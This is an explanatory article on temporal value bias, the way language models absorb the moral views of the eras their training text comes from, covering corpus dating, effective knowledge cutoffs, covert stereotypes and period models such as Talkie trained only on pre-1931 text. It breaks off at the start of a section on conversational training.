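# Temporal value bias: which era's morals a language model learns, and whether it keeps up with moral change

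## What temporal value bias is

Temporal value bias is a language model's tendency to lean towards the moral views of the times when people wrote its training text and judged its answers. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text after learning patterns from a very large collection of texts, its corpus. Moral opinion has changed since many of these texts were written.

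In 1936, Gallup asked Americans whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her, and 18% approved while 72% disapproved. By 1969, 55% approved and 40% disapproved. The National Opinion Research Center repeated the question in 1998 and, as Gallup reports, found 81% in favour. When YouGov asked in October 2025, 88% approved. The wording varied slightly between polls before 1972, according to Our World in Data (2017), but such small changes could hardly explain a rise of 70 points. A single corpus can contain text from all of these decades, so a model's answer may resemble public opinion in 1936, 1998 or 2025, and it may or may not change when public opinion does.

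### How a model picks up moral associations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

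This process can pick up moral views from text that never mentions morality. Suppose the text so far reads "A wife whose husband earns a good wage should". The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the author wrote. The penalty is about 0.7 for a word forecast at 50% and 4.6 for one forecast at 1%. The average penalty is lowest when the forecasts match the frequencies in the text. If 70 of 100 such passages go on to say that she should stay at home, and 30 that she should work if she likes, the best forecast is 70% for the first and 30% for the second. A model that makes this forecast has absorbed the balance of opinion among the people who wrote those passages, whichever era they wrote in.

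Which era's values a model expresses also depends on the prompt. Spelling, prices and turns of phrase indicate when a text was written, so a model tends to continue a prompt written like a 1930s newspaper as a 1930s newspaper would. Without such clues, the model produces a blend of periods, in proportions that depend on how much text from each period is in the corpus. Those proportions can differ a good deal from how many people held each view.

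In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether moral distinctions arise during pretraining. They studied seven base models and the assistant version of each, using five categories from a theory in moral psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). For each category, they averaged the model's internal activity over short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting ones to get a direction inside the model. They then checked whether this direction separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with the category from a baseline of ordinary social conventions. It did in all 35 pairings of base model and category, though weakly in some. Next-word prediction is evidently enough for a model to tell moral subjects apart. But this result doesn't show which era's morals the model learned, since a model can represent authority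 as a moral matter whether or not the writers in its corpus thought wives should obey their husbands. The influence of an era is visible in period models, which developers pretrain only on text from before a stated date. The Polish period models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on pre-1918 print, reproduce the prejudices of that print along with its language.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, ratings of its replies and sometimes written principles. Yu and colleagues found that it changed the model's existing moral distinctions unevenly. The care category became more distinct in one Llama model, while all five categories became less distinct in one Qwen model.

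Training on example answers can also change a model's stated positions quickly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained the same base models on two different collections of example answers and tracked their stance on contested topics. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points. Most of that rise came in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca, the other collection, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Further training on standard preference data, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed little, because both answers in a pair tended to take the same stance. The model's positions did shift when the researchers built pairs with opposed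 stances.

Example answers also come from a particular period. A model trained on WildChat learns to answer in the style of an early-2020s chatbot, however old its corpus is.

### Verdict, estimate and indirect attitude

Studies of "a model's values" measure at least three different things, and often run them together.

Temporal value bias shows most plainly in a model's own verdicts, such as whether it is acceptable for a particular woman to take a job. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to guess whether a model would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Half the design used Talkie, a period model whose training text stops at 1930, and half used GPT-5.5. Talkie's answers are the verdicts of a system built from what people in 1930 printed, and Yakura and colleagues warn that they do not establish what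 those people believed.

A population estimate, unlike a verdict, gives the share of Americans the model thinks would approve. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses the question "Do you think most people would agree with this statement?" More often, researchers ask for a full response distribution, the percentage of people choosing each answer. Such an estimate can be right or wrong in a way that a verdict cannot. A model could correctly report that 18% of Americans approved of working wives in 1936 while approving of them itself. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) describes a method between the two, called emulation, in which the model answers many times as a respondent and the researcher counts the answers.

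Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the answer a model was most likely to give with the percentages it wrote out when asked for a distribution. They used questions from the World Values Survey, which puts the same questions to people in many countries every few years. When prompts named a country, the model's most likely answer differed from the option it gave the highest percentage on 37% of questions, averaged over three open models. When no country was named, the two differed on 32% to 44% of questions. The models' direct answers were also concentrated on one or two options far more than real populations' answers are. A researcher who uses written percentages to estimate which era's values a model holds may therefore be measuring what the model has learned about people, which shows rather little about what it will tell a user.

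A model's indirect attitudes show only in its choices, when nobody has asked about the group or principle at stake. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The adjectives the models chose for writers of African American English most closely matched the stereotypes Americans reported in 1933. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the answers were closest to the stereotypes reported in 2012. So one model's direct and indirect attitudes can match periods about eighty years apart. The 1933 stereotypes are only the nearest match, because the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people.

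The newest of those models is GPT-4, but some form of the gap persists in later models. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found that models mostly avoid stereotyped answers when a question names a group but give more of them when it only hints at one. The gap is not universal, however. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of a Dutch urban youth variety, found that indirect and stated attitudes were positively correlated across models (0.58 and 0.67).

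In the working wife example, a hypothetical model might approve of her job when asked, which fits the 2020s. It might estimate that 78% of Americans approve, which fits the 1980s. When asked to plan a family's move to another city, it might follow the husband's career every time without comment, which fits an earlier period. A study that took only one of these three measurements would miss that no single year describes the model.

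### Frozen, lagging, mixed or ahead

A model's outlook can stand in four relations to moral change.

| Relation | Meaning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The outlook never moves | Successive releases, trained on newer text, give the same answers while surveyed opinion shifts |
| Lagging | The outlook moves, but late | Each release fits a later survey than its predecessor did, yet still not the newest one |
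| Mixed | The outlook combines several eras | Different questions, or different ways of asking, fit years that lie far apart |
| Ahead | The model holds views that surveyed majorities do not yet hold | Answers lie beyond the newest survey in the direction of change, and later surveys move towards them |

Researchers need to test at least two releases of a model, from before and after a change in public morals, to tell whether its values are frozen or lagging. Releases sometimes differ sharply. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that three versions of GPT-4o had nearly the same value priorities, while one version of Mistral Small departed abruptly from the usual pattern. But some of the difference between any two tests is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the same version of a GPT model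 gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. Old releases also become unavailable. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) could show a change in xAI's Grok only by using saved conversations with Grok 3, which nobody can query any more.

A single model may also show too little change in opinion between past years, which is easy to confuse with a frozen outlook. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to estimate a country's survey answers in an earlier and a later year. Where opinion had really shifted, both estimates were closer to the survey from the same one of those two years in 80% to 87% of cases. The next release could show equally little change but centre on a later year, and it would then be lagging or up to date rather than frozen.

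*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) measured lag by having four 2026 models estimate national answers to World Values Survey questions, with no year in the prompt, and then finding the survey that each estimate fitted best. On average, that survey was 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 7 years older for Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus in between. These are estimates of what populations believe, so they don't show which era the models' own moral judgments come from. The method is also biased towards finding lag, because no estimate can match a survey later than the newest one, so random error would give even a model with no true lag a score above zero.

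The same experiment also contains hints that models can be ahead of moral change. Daryani and colleagues placed the answers on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to "self-expression", which covers tolerance, gender equality and participation. Most countries have moved towards the secular and self-expression ends. Claude and GPT placed countries slightly too near the self-expression end and slightly too near the traditional end, so they were a little ahead on self-expression and a little behind on secular values. The differences are small, under a tenth of a unit on axes where countries spread over about 1.4 units.

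"Ahead" is the hardest of the four to establish. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found models more accepting of abortion than the world average, but that average pools very different countries. An answer ahead of it may match the present majority in one of them, so a difference between countries can be mistaken for a difference between eras. Distance from a human baseline also doesn't show whether a model is ahead. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the larger models' ratings of 116 moral scenarios were further from those of a sample of Americans, which could mean the models were ahead or just unusual. Only later surveys can settle the question, and opinion may not keep moving in the same direction. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries out of 40, including Japan and India, whose values had reversed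 their earlier course.

### Why old does not mean wrong

Temporal value bias concerns the era an outlook comes from. Showing that it is a fault requires a separate moral argument. The majority view of 1936 on working wives is not wrong just because it dates from 1936. Someone who rejects it needs a reason, such as that it denied women a freedom men took for granted, and that reason would have been just as good in 1936.

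Several Soviet successor states moved towards traditional and survival values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. A model whose values date from just before that shift would be both out of date and more liberal than the public there. Even in the American polls, the youngest generation is not the most approving. YouGov found that 94% of people aged 65 and over approved of working wives, compared with 85% of adults under 30.

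Some writers doubt that recent moral change is improvement. Robin Hanson's blog post *Why Modernist Value Changes?* links modern shifts in values to "maladaptive cultural drift". Whether or not Hanson is right, "newer is better" is itself a moral claim. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compares models' answers with human rights as well as with survey majorities. Human rights are a suitable kind of standard because a right does not lapse when a majority in some year opposes it.

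The first practical step is to find out when people wrote the text in the training corpus. The next is to test which moral views period models reproduce, since their known dates make them useful for comparison. Repeated opinion surveys can then help date a present-day model's views, and closer checks can tell whether it reflects one era's outlook or a mixture, and reveal old stereotypes. Later steps examine the moral changes a model misses after its training text ends, the separate effects of pretraining and post-training, and how models portray past societies. These results are needed to judge whether the bias merely delays moral change or contributes to value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to revise.

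## Finding out when a model's training text was written

Few developers publish the text they used to train their best-known models, so researchers study open corpora, which anyone can search, and look for signs of the text's age in the models' answers and errors. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) counts more than 90 Common Crawl archives since 2013, each covering two to three billion web addresses. The web portion of the training data for the GPT and Llama models also draws on Common Crawl.

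### Four dates for one document

Suppose a minister wrote a sermon on marriage in 1861. A publisher printed it in a collection in 1874, a library put a scan online in 2008, and Common Crawl fetched the page in 2013, 2017 and 2021. The sermon reflects the morals of 1861, but the date of writing is usually the hardest of these dates to recover.

| Date | Where researchers look for it | What misleads them |
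|---|---|---|
| Written | The wording, the author's lifetime | Quotations, modernised spelling, later prefaces |
| Published | Library catalogues, dates printed on articles | Reprints, periodicals catalogued as a whole run |
| Put online | Page metadata, upload records | Scans of old books, pages moved to a new address |
| Crawled | The crawl's own index | The same page fetched many times |

Even a major library's catalogue often lacks usable dates. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, tried to date the 1,075,899 volumes in Harvard Library's share of Google Books, a scanning project that Harvard joined in 2006. The catalogue gave a usable year for only 68% of them. The rest included periodicals, whose date fields tended to cover the publication's whole run, and books with partial dates such as "18uu". Of the volumes with a usable year, 89% came from 1820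 to 1920, but sorting by upload date would place all the volumes after 2005.

Checking catalogue fields against each other can miss wrong dates. *Wieszcz-XIX*, the corpus of pre-1918 Polish print, compared the catalogue year with the year in the file's identifier for 166,648 documents and found that they matched in 98.6% of cases. But a reprint labelled with the reprint's year would pass that check. The catalogue dates were also unreliable for scans uploaded from outside the libraries.

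When records don't give a reliable date for a document, a researcher can estimate one from the wording. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on time in question answering, calls this document dating. One early method builds a simple word-frequency model for each period and picks the period in which the document's vocabulary was most common. This method is likely to misdate a 2024 blog post that quotes a long passage of Victorian advice, or a Victorian book in modernised spelling.

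### Why most of a web corpus is recent

To estimate how much of a corpus dates from each year, a researcher draws a random sample of documents, dates each one, and adds up the tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each year. A repeated page counts each time it appears in the corpus. Common Crawl suits this approach because its index lists every page in a snapshot, so the chance of drawing any given page is known (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). Only 58% of the 194.9 billion page captures in that study yielded at least 500 characters of clean text.

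Large corpora usually give only the date each page was crawled, which is the latest date the text could have been written. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) sorted 29 trillion tokens of English web text into 114 crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They removed duplicates within each month but not between months, because a revised page may contain new facts. A page unchanged since 2009 can therefore appear under both 2013 and 2024.

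The earliest date is easier to reason about. There were no web pages before 1991, so somebody had to type in or scan everything older. Libraries have scanned a great deal of text, but the web has far more. The public-domain part of the Harvard collection, nearly a million books, comes to 242 billion tokens. FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, has 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). Adding the Harvard books to FineWeb would enlarge it by 1.6%.

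Ordinary web crawls also pick up little of this older material. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, assembled two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text, including many books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. They found that less than 2% of the pages in FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains overlapped with their collection. One reason is that crawls mostly collect ordinary web pages, while much of Common Corpus comes from PDF files.

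The years a corpus mentions are another clue, though a rough one. For *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In 2008" in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model whose text runs to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the main part of the corpus and 2010 in a smaller, selected part. Since people write more about the past than the future, these peaks probably make the text look older than it is.

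Changes in crawling can also look like changes in the web. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compared three open corpora year by year and found that vocabulary, grammar and subject matter all drifted steadily away from those of 2013. The sharpest change came in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage and the number of websites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. A researcher studying moral language in these corpora could easily mistake this for a sudden change of opinion. Text written by language models complicates the comparison further after 2022.

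Common Crawl also favours some pages over others, because it ranks them by their position in the network of links. Paris and colleagues found that its crawls fit a model in which a well-linked core returns in crawl after crawl. A corpus may therefore miss obscure new pages and, unless the developer removes duplicates, contain dozens of copies of an old page with many links to it.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

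Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which little or none of a model's training text was written. Most of the text can be much older, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data*. They took the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model they tested, they measured perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction penalty per token, and it is low for text that resembles the model's training text. They called the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

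Models trained on the Pile, an open corpus with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as expected. The RedPajama model's corpus had a copy from March 2023, yet the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the corpus and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. New crawls had brought in old pages, and the software for removing duplicates had missed copies with trivial differences, such as extra spaces. The developers of one Falcon model had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from copies on other sites, mostly from around 2020.

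Some months' versions may be easier for any model to predict, and Cheng and colleagues' scaling doesn't correct for this. But their search of the corpora makes the results more convincing, since the months with the most copies tended to have low perplexity.

The gap has persisted in newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the method on five base models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, all with a cutoff of December 2023, and found effective cutoffs 37 to 63 months earlier.

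Tests of recent facts give very different results. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. They plotted each model's accuracy by month and looked for the first month in which accuracy had dropped to its lower level. That month matched the stated cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. For GPT-6 Astra it was June 2026, two months after the stated cutoff, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was four months after.

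Even these cutoffs are not sharp. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall for events in October 2025 and reached its low level only for events in June 2026. Its knowledge of market prices ran out in March 2026 and its knowledge of economic policy in August. Anthropic gives two dates for Haiku 4.5: February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the full training data. Post-training can make a cutoff harder still to locate by teaching a model to decline questions about events after a declared date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok 4's refusals rose sharply just as the quality of its answers dropped, for events in late 2024.

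The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Questions about share prices show the newest facts a model has learned, while perplexity on old Wikipedia versions shows which period the model has processed the most copies from. The second is closer to what researchers need to study values, because a model can have learned the interest rate of May 2026 even if most of what it has learned about marriage comes from pages written in 2012.

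van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar split within single models. They gave base models the words "In 1960 there", then the same phrase with other years, and noted when the likeliest next verb changed from "was" or "were" to "is", "are" or "will". On average the change came within a year of the true cutoff. Yet when they prompted two base versions of OLMo 2 to name the latest Olympic host city, the latest US president and other titles that change hands, only 4% of the answers were current, while 81% were real but out of date. So a model's verbs can fit 2023 while most of its facts are older.

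### What a few years' difference does

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured how the age of pretraining text affects a model's performance. They trained four models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on web text scraped up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then trained each model further on dated tasks using news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on material from different years. Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered performance by about 0.4 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for each year between the further training and the test. Further training on examples from the same year as the test did not remove the effect of old pretraining text. Models with 20 million parameters showed almost no effect from the age of the pretraining text, so a model may need to be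 fairly large to pick up the differences between years.

In a newer experiment with finer time steps, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each crawl year of three corpora. They tested each model on text from the other years and compared its prediction errors with those of a model trained on the test year. The extra error grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text, and it was larger when the training text was the older of the two. Longpre and colleagues had found the same asymmetry.

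Neither study tested moral judgement, so the points models lost at recognising which newspaper published an article don't show how they would judge whether a wife should obey her husband. Both studies do show that models absorb differences between text written only a few years apart, and that later training doesn't automatically erase them.

Text that comes late in training can influence a model out of proportion to its share of the tokens. When *TiC-LM* trained models on one month of web text after another without revisiting earlier months, the models forgot much of what they had learned from the oldest crawls. Mixing older text back in reduced the forgetting. In OLMo 2, the change from past to present tense came at 2021 or 2022 after the main stage of pretraining, and at 2023 or 2024 after a second, smaller stage on selected text.

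### Who wrote the text

Even perfectly dated text would omit most people's moral views, because most people never wrote them down. In the nineteenth century most of the world's adults could not write. Of those who could, few found a publisher, and libraries kept only part of what publishers printed. The views of a mill worker's wife on paid work, for example, survive mainly, if at all, in what clergymen, novelists and reformers wrote about women like her.

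Uneven scanning narrows the record further. Models do worse on the history of regions whose records were digitised late or unevenly, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). A few publications can also dominate the scanned text. *Wieszcz-XIX* traced a spelling change in print from Warsaw, Kraków and Lwów, and the largest source supplied a median of 47% of the examples for a given city and decade. An apparent change in Polish opinion between two decades could therefore reflect only a change in which newspaper dominates the sample.

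Copyright leaves open corpora with little text from the decades between 1931 and the 1990s. Langlais and colleagues include books and periodicals only after the rights have expired, which in the United States currently means works published before 1931, and text from the web begins in the 1990s. Most Americans came to approve of working wives in the decades between, so an open corpus may contain plenty of text from before and after this change but little of the argument that produced it. Closed models may have a smaller gap. Developers trained numerous models on Books3, a collection of digitised books, before a copyright complaint led to its removal. Rights holders also limit new text. Common Crawl has stopped collecting *New York Times* articles and has removed them from recent crawls.

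Developers then filter what is left, many of them with a program that scores each page by its resemblance to text they consider good. Longpre and colleagues report that GPT-3's filter used Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text, while LLaMA's used pages that Wikipedia cites. The strictest quality setting they tested kept only 46% of a web corpus. Such a filter favours people who write like encyclopedia editors and published authors, regardless of their share of the public.

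People who post often online also have an outsized influence. Someone who posts 20 comments a day for ten years contributes 73,000 comments and someone who only reads contributes none, though an opinion survey would count each of them once.

### Why the average year does not date the values

The average year of a corpus is a poor guide to when its texts were written. Suppose a corpus has 900 billion tokens of web text, written in 2018 on average, and 100 billion tokens of old books, written in 1890 on average. Weighted by tokens, the average year is 2005, though 90% of the corpus is recent and it may contain no text from 2005.

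Now suppose the developer values the books for their prose and trains on them four times. They then supply 400 billion of the 1,300 billion tokens the model processes, or 31%, and the average year falls to 1979. Training on them nine times would raise their share to half and lower the average year to 1954. The influence of the books would probably grow more slowly than this, since a model tends to learn less from each repetition. Real developers do weight text this way. The Pile, for example, includes its copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on a version without the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies from the web then counted for more.

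Neither average gives the date of any particular attitude, because that date depends on where the corpus discusses the subject and what the writers say about it. Suppose the old books contain 90 passages per million tokens on whether wives should obey their husbands, and the web text contains 5. For child labour in factories, suppose the old books contain 10 per million and the web text 20.

| In the invented corpus | Wives obeying husbands | Child labour in factories |
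|---|---|---|
| Passages in old books | 9 million, 80% approving | 1 million, 60% approving |
| Passages in web text | 4.5 million, 10% approving | 18 million, 2% approving |
| Approving overall, books used once | 57% | 5% |
| Approving overall, books used four times | 72% | 13% |

Two-thirds of the passages about obedience are old, even though nine-tenths of the corpus is recent, and most of them are favourable. Child labour in factories is just as much a nineteenth-century subject, but the model learns about it mainly from recent writers who condemn it. The model therefore learns an old attitude to obedience and a modern one to child labour from the same corpus.

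A historian who attacks child labour may first set out the mill owners' case for it, so the model learns the argument along with the rejection. A word count would treat this passage as evidence of the old attitude. Crude filters can also confuse condemnation with endorsement. The original version of C4, a well-known web corpus, left out every page containing a word from a list of obscenities and slurs, including pages that quoted a slur to object to it.

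To date an attitude, a researcher has to find the passages on that subject, date them, and record whether each writer endorses the view, rejects it or only reports it. The overall age of the corpus is a poor guide to the age of the attitudes in it. Hofmann and colleagues found covert stereotypes closest to those of 1933 in models including GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, even though web pages made up between 90% and 100% of each of these three models' training text, by Longpre and colleagues' count.

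## Building a model from one period's text alone

Researchers cannot easily trace a present-day model's moral attitudes to a particular era, so they need a comparison, such as a period model, whose attitudes should come from its stated date or earlier.

Asking a present-day model to write as if it were 1884 would be far cheaper than training one on period text, and the results can look convincing. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could answer as a particular kind of English-language writer from 1831 to 1930, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. When they asked GPT-6 for something from 1884, a program trained to date prose usually placed the answer within four years of that date. But the strongest models overplayed whatever now seems most foreign about the period. Characters in novels said "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and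 women became exaggeratedly pious. A researcher who took this piety as evidence of Victorian morals would be measuring a modern idea of the Victorians.

Further training on old text doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that it produced prose that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may require pretraining on period prose. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth give the underlying reason in *History LLMs*: a model trained on modern text keeps its knowledge of what came later, whatever the prompt.

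### Collecting and dating the text

Talkie was the largest period model its developers knew of when they released it in April 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) pretrained it on English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law published through the end of 1930. They chose that cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States, so the date has no special meaning in the history of morals.

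Other teams have built smaller models with earlier or more varied cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text ends just before the First World War. Göttlich and colleagues' Ranke-4B is a family of models with different cutoffs. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese trained on books composed before the First Opium War.

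| Model | Training text | Tokens in corpus | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | English, before 1931 | 260 billion | 13 billion | 20 |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700 to 1913 | 54 billion | 7.24 billion | 7 |
| Ranke-4B | Cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946 | 80 billion | 4 billion | 20 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | Polish, 1800 to 1918 | 6.7 billion | 0.35 billion | 19 |
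| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, before 1840 | 1.2 billion | 0.98 billion | 1 |

The last column matters because a common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. *Wieszcz-XIX* points out that, by this rule, a corpus of a million words supports a model of only about 100,000 parameters. Developers with less text than the rule calls for can train on it repeatedly, as Luo and colleagues did by going through their corpus 2.59 times. But they can't produce new text from 1890, so period models are likely to remain much smaller than the best present-day ones.

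Library records give most English books a date, however imperfect, but the open collections of old Chinese text give at best the name of a dynasty. For the first version of the corpus, Liu used a program that assigned each book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The resulting corpus included twentieth-century material but almost nothing from the two centuries before 1840. For the second version, Liu had a Claude model classify most of the books from their titles, categories and first 160 characters, and left out 825 that the model could not date.

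Even a well-enforced cutoff sets only the latest date of the text. TypewriterLM's corpus is concentrated between 1800 and 1900, so a "1913 model" has learned mostly from nineteenth-century text. Nearly 98% of the corpus's tokens come from the Harvard collection, which leans towards American publications. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen found that Talkie could write Victorian or 1920s verse depending on the style of the prompt.

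### Transcribing the pages

Every page of Talkie's corpus is a transcription of a physical document. Most such transcriptions come from optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts an image of a page into text. Older OCR systems struggle with complex layouts and poor scans. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on text from these older systems reached 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Cleaning up the errors with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

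Newer transcription systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together, are more accurate. But Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts when transcribing old pages. This is one form of temporal leakage, in which later text or judgments get into a model meant to reflect only an earlier period. The team is developing its own transcription system to avoid the problem.

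Transcription quality also affects whose morals a model learns. Luo and colleagues kept a Harvard book only if its recognition score was above 92, and removed paragraphs shorter than 100 characters. Cheap pamphlets and crowded newspaper columns probably fail such tests more often than well-printed books. In a sample from *Wieszcz-XIX*, 45% of passages were too damaged for anyone to correct.

Cleaning can also destroy evidence of leakage. The Polish project removed lines with too few alphabetic words, which made up about 10% of all lines. Those lines contained 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029, some of which would have helped identify modern documents.

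### Keeping later text out

The simplest leaks are modern documents with old dates. Luo and colleagues traced two such leaks to serials, which library catalogues may date by the year the series began. TypewriterLM correctly answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after the model's cutoff. The likely source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus included recent volumes of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

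A genuinely old work can also contain later writing. Liu found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor still in one medical classic. *Wieszcz-XIX* includes 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s, because the library classified them by the period of the original work. The project estimates that later text from its literary source makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the total. If 0.1% of Talkie's corpus were later text, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 2,000 long books.

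Developers look for words and years that suggest a document was written after the chosen period, but these can mislead. "Stalin" appeared as an ordinary surname in the Polish press of 1914, and a 1908 loan agreement could mention 1968 as the year of its final payment. In an old encyclopedia, text-recognition software had misread 1289 as 1989. The Polish project therefore required several signs of a late date before excluding a document on weak evidence such as years.

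For Talkie, Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to identify anachronistic documents from short sequences of words, but it missed some. When they asked who was president in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, though with some wrong dates. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

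Moral leakage is harder to filter, because a passage can express a later attitude without using any modern words. A 1965 introduction to a Victorian novel might call the heroine's obedience to her husband a waste of her talents. If the introduction mentions no later event, a word filter would probably miss it. The filter could also wrongly remove a real 1920s feminist essay because its language resembles that of the 1960s.

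### Pretraining, and a twin for comparison

Pretraining works the same way on old text as on new text, though small choices can still matter. For example, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, from their own corpus so that it would not contain modern vocabulary.

Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a "modern twin" that had the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on FineWeb. Comparing Talkie with a commercial model would have confused the effect of its era with the effects of size and design. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard knowledge tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

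Underwood and colleagues tested how well each model in the pair predicts period writing by checking whether it gave a genuine period answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic alternatives. Talkie chose correctly on 40% of fill-in-the-gap questions and its twin on 18%. For longer answers, which had to suit a particular kind of writer, the scores were 25% and 14%. The choice of corpus clearly affects what a model treats as likely for someone to say. But further training on period text raised a small present-day model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 9% to 36% on the gap questions, so part of Talkie's advantage is probably style, which a modern model can also learn.

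Even the twin does not isolate the effect of time. The project's code page, talkie-lm, warns that the two corpora also differ a good deal in subject matter. Talkie learned from patents and court reports, while the twin learned from ordinary web pages. If the two models disagree about a wife's duties, one reason might be that judges and bloggers discuss marriage for different purposes. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* release page lists the twin only as a base model, so there is no ready-made modern counterpart to Talkie's chat version.

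Another way to isolate the effect of time is to train models the same way with different cutoffs, as in the Ranke-4B family. If the 1929 and 1939 models differed on unemployment relief, for example, the text of the 1930s would be a natural explanation. Such differences may understate how fast opinion changed, because a model with a later cutoff can also learn from the earlier text. Göttlich and colleagues want the models to reproduce a period's normative judgments as well as its beliefs and uncertainties, and they restrict both pretraining and later training to text from before each cutoff.

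Outsiders have had little chance to check how well this works. Göttlich and colleagues said the project's public repository would "soon" describe the full training process. According to daily.dev's summary of the repository, the team planned to release the training data, model checkpoints and code, with controlled access to sensitive material. Luo and colleagues' comparison of downloadable period models does not include Ranke-4B.

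Talkie and TypewriterLM are easier to examine. Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM with its corpus, so others can trace a suspicious answer to its source. Talkie's base and chat models have a permissive licence, but the release did not include the training text when Willison (2026) wrote about it in *Introducing talkie*.

### Teaching it to converse

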